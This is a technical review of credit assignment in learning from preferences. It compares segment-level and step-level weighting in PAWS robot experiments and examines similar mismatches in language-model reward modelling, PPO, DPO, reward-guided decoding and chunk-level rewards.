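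Errors in real step values are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring steps look alike and a network tends to make similar mistakes on them. If errors on adjacent steps have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, averaging 64 steps reduces the error by a factor of about 2, instead of the 8 expected if the errors were independent.

Training on comparisons has the opposite effect because it corrects a segment's total, so overrated steps tend to occur alongside underrated ones. For a network that scores each step separately, the consistency explanation therefore means that segment totals should be much more accurate than they would be if step errors were independent.

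### One model, two updates

In their main test of the explanation, Taranovic and colleagues trained policies on the ten robot-arm tasks, some with segment weights, as in PAWS, and others with a separate weight for each step. These are the average success rates.

| Comparisons | Utility model | Segment weights | Step weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Perceptron | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
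| 500 | Perceptron | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

All four gaps are larger than chance would explain. With 500 comparisons, segment weights did better than step weights on all ten tasks with the Transformer and on nine with the perceptron. The exception was pulling a lever, where the perceptron did one point better with step weights. The largest gap was at opening a door, where the Transformer's success rate was 96% with segment weights and 64% with step weights. According to the paper, segment weights help most when comparisons are scarce, but the perceptron's gap was 11 points with either amount of data, and the Transformer's grew from 8 points to 15 with more data.

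The perceptron takes one state-action pair at a time under both updates, so unfamiliar input cannot explain its 11-point drop. The drop must come from errors in the step values or from the way the update uses them. If unfamiliar input did further harm, the Transformer should drop more than the perceptron. It dropped more with 500 comparisons but less with 50.

The paper does not specify what input the Transformer received when the update used single steps. If it received each step alone, the input was unlike anything in its training. If it received the whole segment and the update used its 64 outputs separately, the input matched its training, but the outputs could still be poor step values. The Transformer could put the segment's entire score into one output and zeros into the rest, and still fit the comparisons just as well.

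The paper also gives no effective sample size for the step-level version, though it gives one of 10% for PAWS on these tasks, so we don't know how selective the step weights were. If the step-level version had reused the $\lambda$ chosen for segment totals, its weights would have been nearly equal, because a typical step value is far smaller than the sum of 64 of them. The policy would then have performed much like behaviour cloning. But the perceptron version did 6 points worse than behaviour cloning with 50 comparisons and 9 points better with 500, so its weights were probably selective.

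Selective weights hurt when they are mostly noise. Fifty comparisons contain 6,400 steps, and an effective sample size of 10% leaves the equivalent of 640. If errors largely determine which steps those are, the policy imitates roughly a random tenth of the data, which would explain why it did worse than imitating everything. The noisier the weights, the more steps should count, so a fair test would tune the effective sample size separately for each update. Without that, some of the 11 points may come from a poorly chosen effective sample size.

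P-IQL's results in the main benchmark also suggest that the step-level version made poor use of its learned step values. P-IQL relies on such values too, but it scored 9 points higher than the perceptron with step weights when trained on 50 comparisons and 4 points higher with 500. It weights each action using long-run estimates that also add up the values of later steps, so independent errors partly average out. This favours the averaging explanation, although P-IQL also differs from the step-level version in other ways.

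### Changing the length of the segments

In a second test, Taranovic and colleagues varied the length of the segments used for both training and updating, with five random seeds. They kept the number of segments at 1,000 and used more comparisons for shorter segments (10,000 for 64-step segments and 20,000 for 32-step segments, for example), so that the model was always trained on about the same number of steps.

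With one-step segments, the two updates are identical. As segments grew longer, the policy trained with step weights got worse. Most of the decline had happened by a length of about 16, and performance stayed low for longer segments. The policy trained with segment weights was much more stable.

This is good evidence that learning from totals produces worse step values. The step-level update does no averaging at any segment length, so a loss of averaging cannot explain its decline. Even 10,000 comparisons leave the step values ambiguous. The 1,000 segments contain 64,000 step values, but comparing their totals determines at most 999 independent differences. Longer segments also came with fewer comparisons, which may explain part of the decline.

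Both explanations fit the stability of the segment-level update as segments get longer. The comparisons still constrain the totals that the update uses, and each total also averages more step values. Segment-level updates are not always this stable, though. Assmus and colleagues got worse results from SP3O when segments were too short or too long.

A third test kept the utility model fixed. Taranovic and colleagues trained a Transformer on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then cut the segments into shorter pieces for the policy update only. The table gives the success rates, along with the average error per step that each pattern of errors would produce, as a multiple of $\sigma$. The last column assumes that errors cancel exactly over 64 steps but are otherwise random. The average of $k$ errors then has a standard deviation of

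$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{64-k}{63}}.$$

| Steps per piece | Success rate | Independent errors | Errors that cancel over 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% | 0.13 | 0 |
| 32 | 75.8% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 69.9% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 64.3% | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Cutting segments into shorter pieces reduces averaging and breaks consistency at the same time, so the decline in success alone doesn't favour either explanation. The size of the drop at each cut is slightly more informative. The first cut should lower success the least if errors are independent, but the most if they cancel over the full segment, because it then raises the error from zero to 0.13. It lowered success by 2.4 points, and the next two cuts lowered it by a further 5.9 and 5.6, which fits independent errors better. But success need not fall in proportion to the error, and the paper gives no margins of error for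 this test.

The step-level result fits simple averaging less well. If errors were independent across steps, going from eight steps to one would almost triple the error, yet the Transformer with step weights succeeded in 63% of attempts, only one percentage point less than with eight-step pieces. This may be because the Transformer received each eight-step piece by itself, which was unfamiliar input, but received whole segments when the update used single steps. Repeating the test with a perceptron would rule out this complication.

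### What the rank correlation measures

Taranovic and colleagues also tried to measure credit assignment directly, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the main text, they describe the result as a measure of how well a policy preserves the expert's ranking of segments, but in the appendix they explain that they ranked steps within a segment. For each of 1,000 segments per task, they ranked the steps once by how likely the expert policy was to take the recorded action and once by how likely the learned policy was to take it.

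The average correlation was 0.22 for policies trained with segment weights and 0.05 for those trained with step weights. A segment weight contains no information about which of the segment's steps were better, but the policy also learns from how often similar actions occur in good and bad segments. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) shows how this can work. It gave each step the average return of all the trajectories that contained it. In a 50-by-50 grid where the agent received a reward only at the end of an episode, these averages came to point towards the goal along the direct route, although each trajectory's credit was divided equally among its steps.

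The correlation measures how closely the learned policy resembles the expert, not how accurate the utility model's step values are. The expert recorded a quarter of the data, so any method that gives the expert's segments more weight should produce a policy that resembles the expert. Behaviour cloning, which uses no weights, might also have a positive correlation, but the paper does not report it.

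The correlation also predicts success poorly. On the plate-sliding task, the two updates had almost the same correlation (0.27 and 0.26), but the success rate was 74% with segment weights and 52% with step weights. On the lever-pulling task, the policy trained with segment weights had the lower correlation (−0.26 against −0.10) but the higher success rate (58% against 55%). Across the ten tasks, the improvement in correlation is almost unrelated to the improvement in success.

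### Smoothing and weighting elsewhere

Researchers have tested smoother step values in a related problem, where an agent learns online and receives a single number for each trajectory. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, trained a reward model to predict a trajectory's return from a random sample of $K$ of its $T$ steps. They proved that this adds a penalty to the usual squared error on the total:

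$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{T^2}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)\mathrm{Var}_t\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big]\right].$$

The penalty discourages differences between the rewards of steps in the same trajectory. With $K=1$, the model spreads each trajectory's return evenly over its steps, as Gangwani and colleagues did. With $K=T$, the penalty disappears.

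Ren and colleagues used 64 steps from episodes of up to 1,000 in simulated locomotion tasks, with 30 runs per task. In most tasks, agents trained with the penalty learned faster and ended with better policies than agents trained without it. They usually did better than agents that spread credit evenly, too. Some smoothing therefore helped even though the optimiser still used single steps, but complete smoothing discarded useful information. Unlike in PAWS, the labels were returns and new data kept arriving. Ren and colleagues suggest extending the method to preference-based reward models.

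A single weight per trajectory can also make sense when the true rewards are known and there is no mismatch. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) proposes it for data recorded by several policies. Offline algorithms often stay close to the average recorded behaviour, which limits their performance if only a few trajectories are good. The method treats a trajectory's return as evidence of how good its policy was, and gives better trajectories more weight. PAWS may benefit in the same way, because its segment scores may mainly identify which of the four policies made a recording.

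However, robots can benefit from distinguishing between parts of a successful attempt. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes robot policies using only whether each episode succeeded. Weighting behaviour by its viability alone beat the other methods on three tasks. Adding a weight for efficiency shortened successful attempts on all three, by 32 to 162 frames on average, apparently because it gave less weight to wasted motion. A single weight per episode could not separate wasted motion from useful motion within it.

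### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simulated judge makes it possible to measure step errors directly. Its log-probability for each recorded action is an approximate true advantage, which researchers could compare with the learned step value after adjusting for scale and the arbitrary constant. They could then calculate

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the errors in segment totals}}{64 \times \text{variance of the errors in step values}}.$$

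If errors are independent, $\rho$ is 1. A value near zero would mean that errors cancel within segments, as the consistency explanation predicts. A value well above 1 would mean that errors are shared across a segment, so averaging cannot remove them. Measuring $\rho$ requires no policy training.

The same log-probabilities could serve as a reference for the policy updates. One policy would use them as step weights and another would use their segment totals, each with the effective sample size that works best for it. Neither policy relies on a learned model, so there is no mismatch and no learning error to average out. If step weights do much better than segment weights, the problem in the PAWS experiments lies in the learned values. If segment weights still do as well or better, some of their advantage has another source, such as imitating one good policy throughout a segment.

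Researchers could test whether an update needs whole segments by replacing each learned step value with a weighted average of nearby values and using the results as step weights. *DreamSmooth* (2023), a method for tasks with rare rewards, smooths rewards over time in this way while preserving their sum. *SLOPE* (2026) tried the idea on Meta-World, using a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of eight steps. Averaging with this curve would reduce independent errors by a factor of about 5, compared with 8 for a full segment. If smoothing recovered most of the 11 points that the perceptron lost, exact consistency with the training segments would not be essential.

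*SLOPE* outperformed reward smoothing, which failed on hard tasks such as picking an object out of a hole. But smoothing there had to spread out rare true rewards, not remove errors from learned ones, so the result is only weak evidence about PAWS. For a Transformer, giving each step the score of the 64-step window around it would be better than smoothing single-step outputs, because the window would be as long as the training segments.

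A more direct test would reverse the mismatch by training a perceptron on comparisons of single steps and then updating the policy with 64-step totals. Consistency would favour step weights, while averaging would favour totals if the learned values were noisy enough. Taranovic and colleagues did not test this combination in the segment-length experiment, because they changed the length for training and updating together.

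Segments of mixed quality could show which stage causes the problem. To produce them, a good and a poor policy could take turns controlling the robot, switching every few steps. The utility model and the policy would each train on either mixed or uniform segments, giving four combinations. Training the model on mixed segments should make its step values more accurate, while training the policy on them should make averages less useful. If step weights catch up with PAWS once the model trains on mixed segments, even when the policy trains on uniform ones, poorly determined step values were the main problem. If they catch up only when the policy trains on mixed segments, most of PAWS's lead comes from averaging.

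## Whether the mismatch arises in language-model training

Taranovic and colleagues expect the same mismatch in language models, where each step is the choice of a token (a word or part of one). They write that the standard way of fine-tuning these models on human feedback fits a per-token reward model to comparisons of whole responses, then optimises the policy token by token. Some research methods work this way, but in the standard pipeline the reward model scores complete responses both in training and in use.

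### From one score to many tokens

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, describe the standard pipeline. Developers start from a language model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ that has already learned from example responses. They train a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$ with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses $y$ to the same prompt $x$. The language model then writes new responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts it to increase

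$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term keeps the policy close to its starting point. It splits into one term per token, but PPO computes these terms exactly from the two models' probabilities, so they don't depend on what the reward model learned from the comparisons.

The reward model can output a number at every token, but standard practice uses only the one at the last token, both in training and in use (Nikulkov, 2026, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*).

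PPO still has to assign credit to individual tokens, and it trains a second network, the value model, for this. Given an unfinished response, the value model predicts the final score if the current policy completes it. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in this prediction when the policy adds the token. The value model is both trained and used on unfinished responses, so its training also matches its use.

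In the earlier two-step example, suppose the policy chooses good and bad equally often, and the reward model gives the four combinations their correct totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The expected total is 2.5 after a good first choice and 0.5 after a bad one, which gives the correct difference of 2. After a good first choice, the second choice leads to a total of 3 or 2, which gives the correct difference of 1. PPO recovers the right step values from totals alone because the policy tries all four combinations.

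This only works if the reward model scores all four correctly. If people compared only good-good with bad-bad, the reward model might give bad-good a score of 4, and PPO would then train the policy to produce bad-good. The error comes from the reward model failing to generalise to a new kind of response, so scoring whole responses doesn't prevent it. PAWS is less exposed to this error because it only reweights recorded segments.

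Some algorithms do not use a value model. One is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calls the most popular choice for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. GRPO spreads a response's reward evenly over its tokens, so it resembles PAWS in applying the same judgement to every step.

Taranovic and colleagues' claim does hold for methods that learn a separate reward for each token from comparisons of whole responses and then pass those rewards to PPO. Yin and colleagues cite several such methods, which researchers developed because a single score at the end of a long response is a weak training signal.

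### Scoring half a response

Nikulkov tested how informative a standard reward model's unused outputs are. The models trained on 90% of about 80,000 comparisons, then ranked the pairs of responses in the other 10%, once from the complete text and once from only the first half. The last column shows the results for a modified training method.

| Language model | Whole response, standard | First half, standard | First half, modified |
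|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 51% | 85% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93% | 60% | 89% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 60% | 89% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The standard models did little better on half a response, although the modified models' results show that the first half often contains enough information to predict the winner.

The modified method adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response. If $r_k$ is the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ the final score, the penalties are

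$$a_1\sum_{k<K}(r_k - r_K)^2 + a_2\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_{k-1} - r_k)^2.$$

The first penalty trains every output to predict the final score, and the second trains each output to predict the next one. Both treat the later output as a fixed target, so they don't distort the final score. These are the same two kinds of loss that train value models. Nikulkov used the resulting network as both reward model and value model in PPO, which cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19% without making the language model worse.

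*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of ordinary reward models. It split responses to 50 prompts into blocks of tokens and compared the reward model's score after each block with its final score. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. But some prompts may lead to high scores whatever the response, which would raise this correlation without helping to choose between two responses to the same prompt. The reward models also differ. Nikulkov's read from left to right, and training used only their output at an end marker. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* used a DeBERTa-family model, which reads text in both directions and can treat a truncated response as a short complete one.

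### Steering a frozen model token by token

Reward-guided decoding depends on scores for unfinished text. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model to influence each token as the language model writes. In the experiments of Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, the method took the ten most likely next tokens and scored each candidate $v$ by

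$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) + \beta\, r(x, y_{<i}, v),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen language model and $y_{<i}$ the text so far. It then picked the highest-scoring token or sampled one, with better scores making a token more likely.

ARGS, an earlier method of this kind, uses a reward model trained only on complete responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that such training allows any score for an unfinished response. For example, a reward model that outputs zero until the last token and the correct score there would fit the comparisons perfectly, but it would give the language model no guidance before that token. The theorem does not show that trained networks usually behave this way.

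Their remedy, PARGS, also trains the reward model on the openings of responses. It treats the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response as better than the first $i$ tokens of the other. An opening may be preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so with enough data its score reflects how often people prefer responses that start this way. If people prefer responses with one opening to responses with another 73% of the time, the first opening scores 1 point higher.

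These scores still depend on how the responses in the dataset continued, but when the method is used, the frozen language model generates the rest. The policy also differs from the one standard fine-tuning aims for. To reproduce that policy exactly, the method would have to account for every possible continuation of each candidate token, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Rashid and colleagues prove that each token's probability under PARGS is instead proportional to a ratio of two fine-tuned policies, one for openings of length $i$ and one for openings of length $i-1$.

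The method was tested on summarising forum posts and following general instructions. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, scored 100 outputs per method.

| Method | Summaries | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, highest-scoring token | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampled token | 2.36 | 0.21 |
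| Best of ten whole responses | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not reported |

ARGS improved the summaries considerably, so its scores for unfinished text were probably far from arbitrary, although part of the gain may come from picking the top token instead of sampling. The version of PARGS that also picks the top token, which is the fairest comparison, scored about 0.5 higher on summaries, but the standard error of this difference is about 0.3 if the outputs are independent. PARGS also continued training an existing reward model. The version of PARGS that samples scored 1.64, hardly more than ARGS, when trained on as many partial responses as there were complete ones in the dataset, and it needed at least 1.5 times as many partial responses to exceed 2.3.

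Controlled decoding trains its scorer on continuations written by the frozen language model. This training is closer to how the scorer is used than PARGS's training is. Controlled decoding still did worse than ARGS, so a closer match doesn't guarantee better results.

Choosing the best of ten finished responses avoids scoring unfinished text. This method did much better than PARGS on instruction-following, and GPT-4, used as a judge, also preferred it in 52% of pairs, compared with 29% for PARGS and 19% ties. But generating ten responses adds nine times the compute needed to generate one, while PARGS added about half the compute of one response when a small reward model guided a seven-billion-parameter language model.

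*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains on both partial and complete responses, and uses a reward model trained on complete responses to keep the scores in line with human preferences. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the ideal score that such methods approximate. If a search commits to one opening and returns one continuation of it, the best score for the opening is the expected quality of the finished response. According to the survey, learned scores generally cannot guarantee that a search discards only bad openings.

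### Token rewards from a trained policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, much as CPL trains a robot policy. It scores a response by

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and fits these scores with the Bradley-Terry loss. Some researchers then take the terms of the sum as token rewards for a second round of reinforcement learning. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that the comparisons constrain only the sum. Using its terms one by one therefore creates the mismatch that Taranovic and colleagues describe.

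In practice, though, these rewards are not arbitrary. Nikulkov tested models trained this way, and given only the first halves of two responses, they picked the winner 74% to 80% of the time, far more often than the standard reward models did. A likely reason is that a DPO score sums terms from the whole response, so training adjusts a total that includes the terms from the first half. In a standard reward model, nothing in the loss ties the output halfway through to the final score. Accuracy over half a response doesn't show that single tokens get the right credit, since errors can cancel in the sum. The DPO-trained models were worse than the standard reward models at ranking complete responses, with accuracies of 78% to 84%.

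### Pieces of text as a middle unit

Yin and colleagues argue that single tokens are too small to reward sensibly, since many are only fragments of words, and that one reward for a whole response gives PPO too little guidance. They therefore reward short pieces of text, which they call segments. "Chunks" is clearer here, because people compared whole responses, not the pieces.

To divide a response into chunks, they use the fine-tuned language model's uncertainty about each next token. They measure it by the entropy,

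$$\mathcal{H}_i = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

which is low when one continuation is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. A new chunk starts wherever $\mathcal{H}_i$ exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.75. The idea is that the rest of a phrase is easy to predict once it has begun, while the start of the next phrase is not. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 gave chunks of 10 to 22 tokens on average.

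The reward model gives each of a response's $T$ chunks a reward $r_t$. In the preference loss, the response's score is the average,

$$e_\phi(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

PPO, however, maximises the sum of the chunk rewards, which introduces a separate mismatch because responses differ in length. Suppose one response has 10 chunks worth 1 each and another has 20 chunks worth 0.8 each. The first has the higher average, 1 to 0.8, but the second has the higher sum, 16 to 10.

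Before PPO uses the rewards, Yin and colleagues adjust each one for its position. From 60,000 sampled comparisons, they estimate the mean and standard deviation of rewards at each relative position $p = t/T$, fitting both as straight lines in $\log p$. They then replace $r_t$ by

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - \text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)}$$

and divide the result equally among the chunk's tokens. Subtracting the mean can undo the reversal in the example. With a mean of 0.7 at every position and no rescaling, the sums become 3 and 2, which restores the right order. With a mean of 0.5 they become 5 and 6, and the order stays wrong. Dividing by a standard deviation that varies with position also changes how much each chunk counts, which the preference loss did not take into account.

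Yin and colleagues divide a judgement about a whole response among its chunks. This reduces the number of values that the comparisons leave undetermined, but training and use still don't match. In PAWS and in SP3O's language-model experiment, by contrast, the judge compared the same pieces that the update used.

Their method still did better than rewarding whole responses. They fine-tuned Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, and used AI judges on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate corrected for response length, Arena-Hard gives a win rate against an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench gives an average score.

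| Reward during PPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9% | 25.1% | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Sentences | 25.6% | 32.8% | 7.51 |
| Tokens | 27.8% | 27.2% | 7.58 |
| Chunks | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |
| Chunk model, one score per response | 27.2% | 30.9% | 7.38 |
| Whole-response model, scoring chunks | 14.4% | 11.1% | 6.61 |

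The second-to-last row uses the chunk model the way its training did, averaging its rewards into one score for the response. This is the closest parallel to the main test in the PAWS paper, in which one utility model supplied either segment weights or step weights. Here the result was the opposite, with separate chunk rewards raising the win rate on AlpacaEval by four points. The tables give no margins of error, but with 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points.

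Token rewards divide a judgement into the smallest parts, yet they also did better than whole-response rewards on two other language models. On Llama-3 8B, for instance, the Arena-Hard win rates were 18.7% for whole responses, 26.0% for tokens and 30.4% for chunks. More frequent rewards can therefore help more than the mismatch hurts. This may be because PPO, like SP3O, keeps generating new responses that mix good and bad phrases in different ways.

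The last row of the table shows that a mismatch can also do serious harm. When a model trained to score complete responses was used to reward individual chunks, PPO made the language model worse than before training. Its AlpacaEval responses averaged 691 characters, compared with 2,164 after training with whole-response rewards. The scores for unfinished text may have been unreliable. Each score may also have reflected all the text so far, so that adding them up counted the opening of a response many times. Or the scores may have been negative on average, so that stopping early gave a higher total reward, as in the earlier grid worlds where an additive constant changed the best policy.

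The chunk rewards themselves depend heavily on such constants. Without normalisation, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, and with one mean and standard deviation for all positions it fell to 17.3%. Yin and colleagues explain that openings such as greetings get low rewards, so subtracting a global mean would penalise the policy for being polite. These drops are much larger than the four-point lead of chunks over whole responses. How the method spreads a chunk's reward also matters, though the best way differs between benchmarks. Giving the whole reward to one token instead of dividing it equally lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 26.0% but raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 39.1%.

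### Credit from a checkable answer

Much recent work on credit assignment in language models uses mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. A reward model has to turn human comparisons into scores, whereas a checker labels each response individually, normally as right or wrong, without a learned model. The checker also makes it possible to measure the value of an unfinished solution, which is the probability that the language model will go on to reach the correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the reward for a reasoning step in this way.

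The mismatch can still arise if researchers train a model on final answers and use it to score steps. One such model, Implicit PRM, adds up log-ratios over tokens, like DPO, but fits the sum to a right-or-wrong label. Gao, Chen and colleagues instead train a model on the unfinished solution at every token, using the average of the log-ratios so far to predict whether the solution ends in the right answer. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in mathematical solutions, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of their model scored 39.1, compared with 25.4 for Implicit PRM and 27.8 for a DPO-trained model. GRPO training with their model's rewards gave 16.3% accuracy on reasoning problems, compared with 14.0% using rewards from the DPO-trained model.

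A smaller mismatch remains in Gao, Chen and colleagues' method. Training adjusts the average log-ratio, but the policy update uses changes in the sum. Suppose the log-ratios of ten tokens sum to 10 and the next token adds 1. The average stays at 1, so the predicted chance of success doesn't change, but the token still gets positive credit. They acknowledge that this credit is not a difference in probability. They use it as an additional signal and keep the checker's verdict in the training.

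RREDCoT, which Ielanskyi and colleagues published in June 2026, starts from the checker's reward and divides it among parts of the reasoning without training another model. It first splits the reasoning at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until it reaches a set number of chunks. After each chunk, it computes how likely the language model would be to give the known correct answer at that point, $\hat R_t$, and how likely it would be to write out a reference solution, $\hat v_t$. A chunk's share of the reward is proportional to

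$$\hat R_{t+1} - \hat R_t + \hat v_{t+1} - \hat v_t.$$

Leaving out the reference solution, suppose that the probability of the correct answer is 10% at the start and after the first chunk, 60% after the second and 80% after the third. The three chunks' shares are then 0, 71% and 29%. GRPO would give every token the same credit.

The direct way to measure a chunk's contribution is to generate many continuations from each point and count how many succeed. For 30 competition problems with up to 40 chunks each, this took Ielanskyi and colleagues 100 GPU-hours. RREDCoT's estimates agreed fairly well with these counts, especially late in the reasoning. Earlier on, RREDCoT makes the language model answer when it would normally have kept thinking. The method also undervalues correct approaches that differ from the reference solution.

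Ielanskyi and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 72.2% with GRPO and to 74.5% with RREDCoT. RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four benchmarks and slightly worse on the fifth. Its largest lead, 5.8 points on a 30-problem competition, is fewer than two problems. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, so GRPO could have trained for longer with the same amount.

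Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the shares add up to one. In this experiment, however, they divided the shares by the sum of their absolute values. If some chunks make the correct answer less likely, their shares are negative and the total falls below one. For example, changes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 give shares that add up to 0.6. The guarantee then no longer applies, even though the reward comes from a reliable checker.
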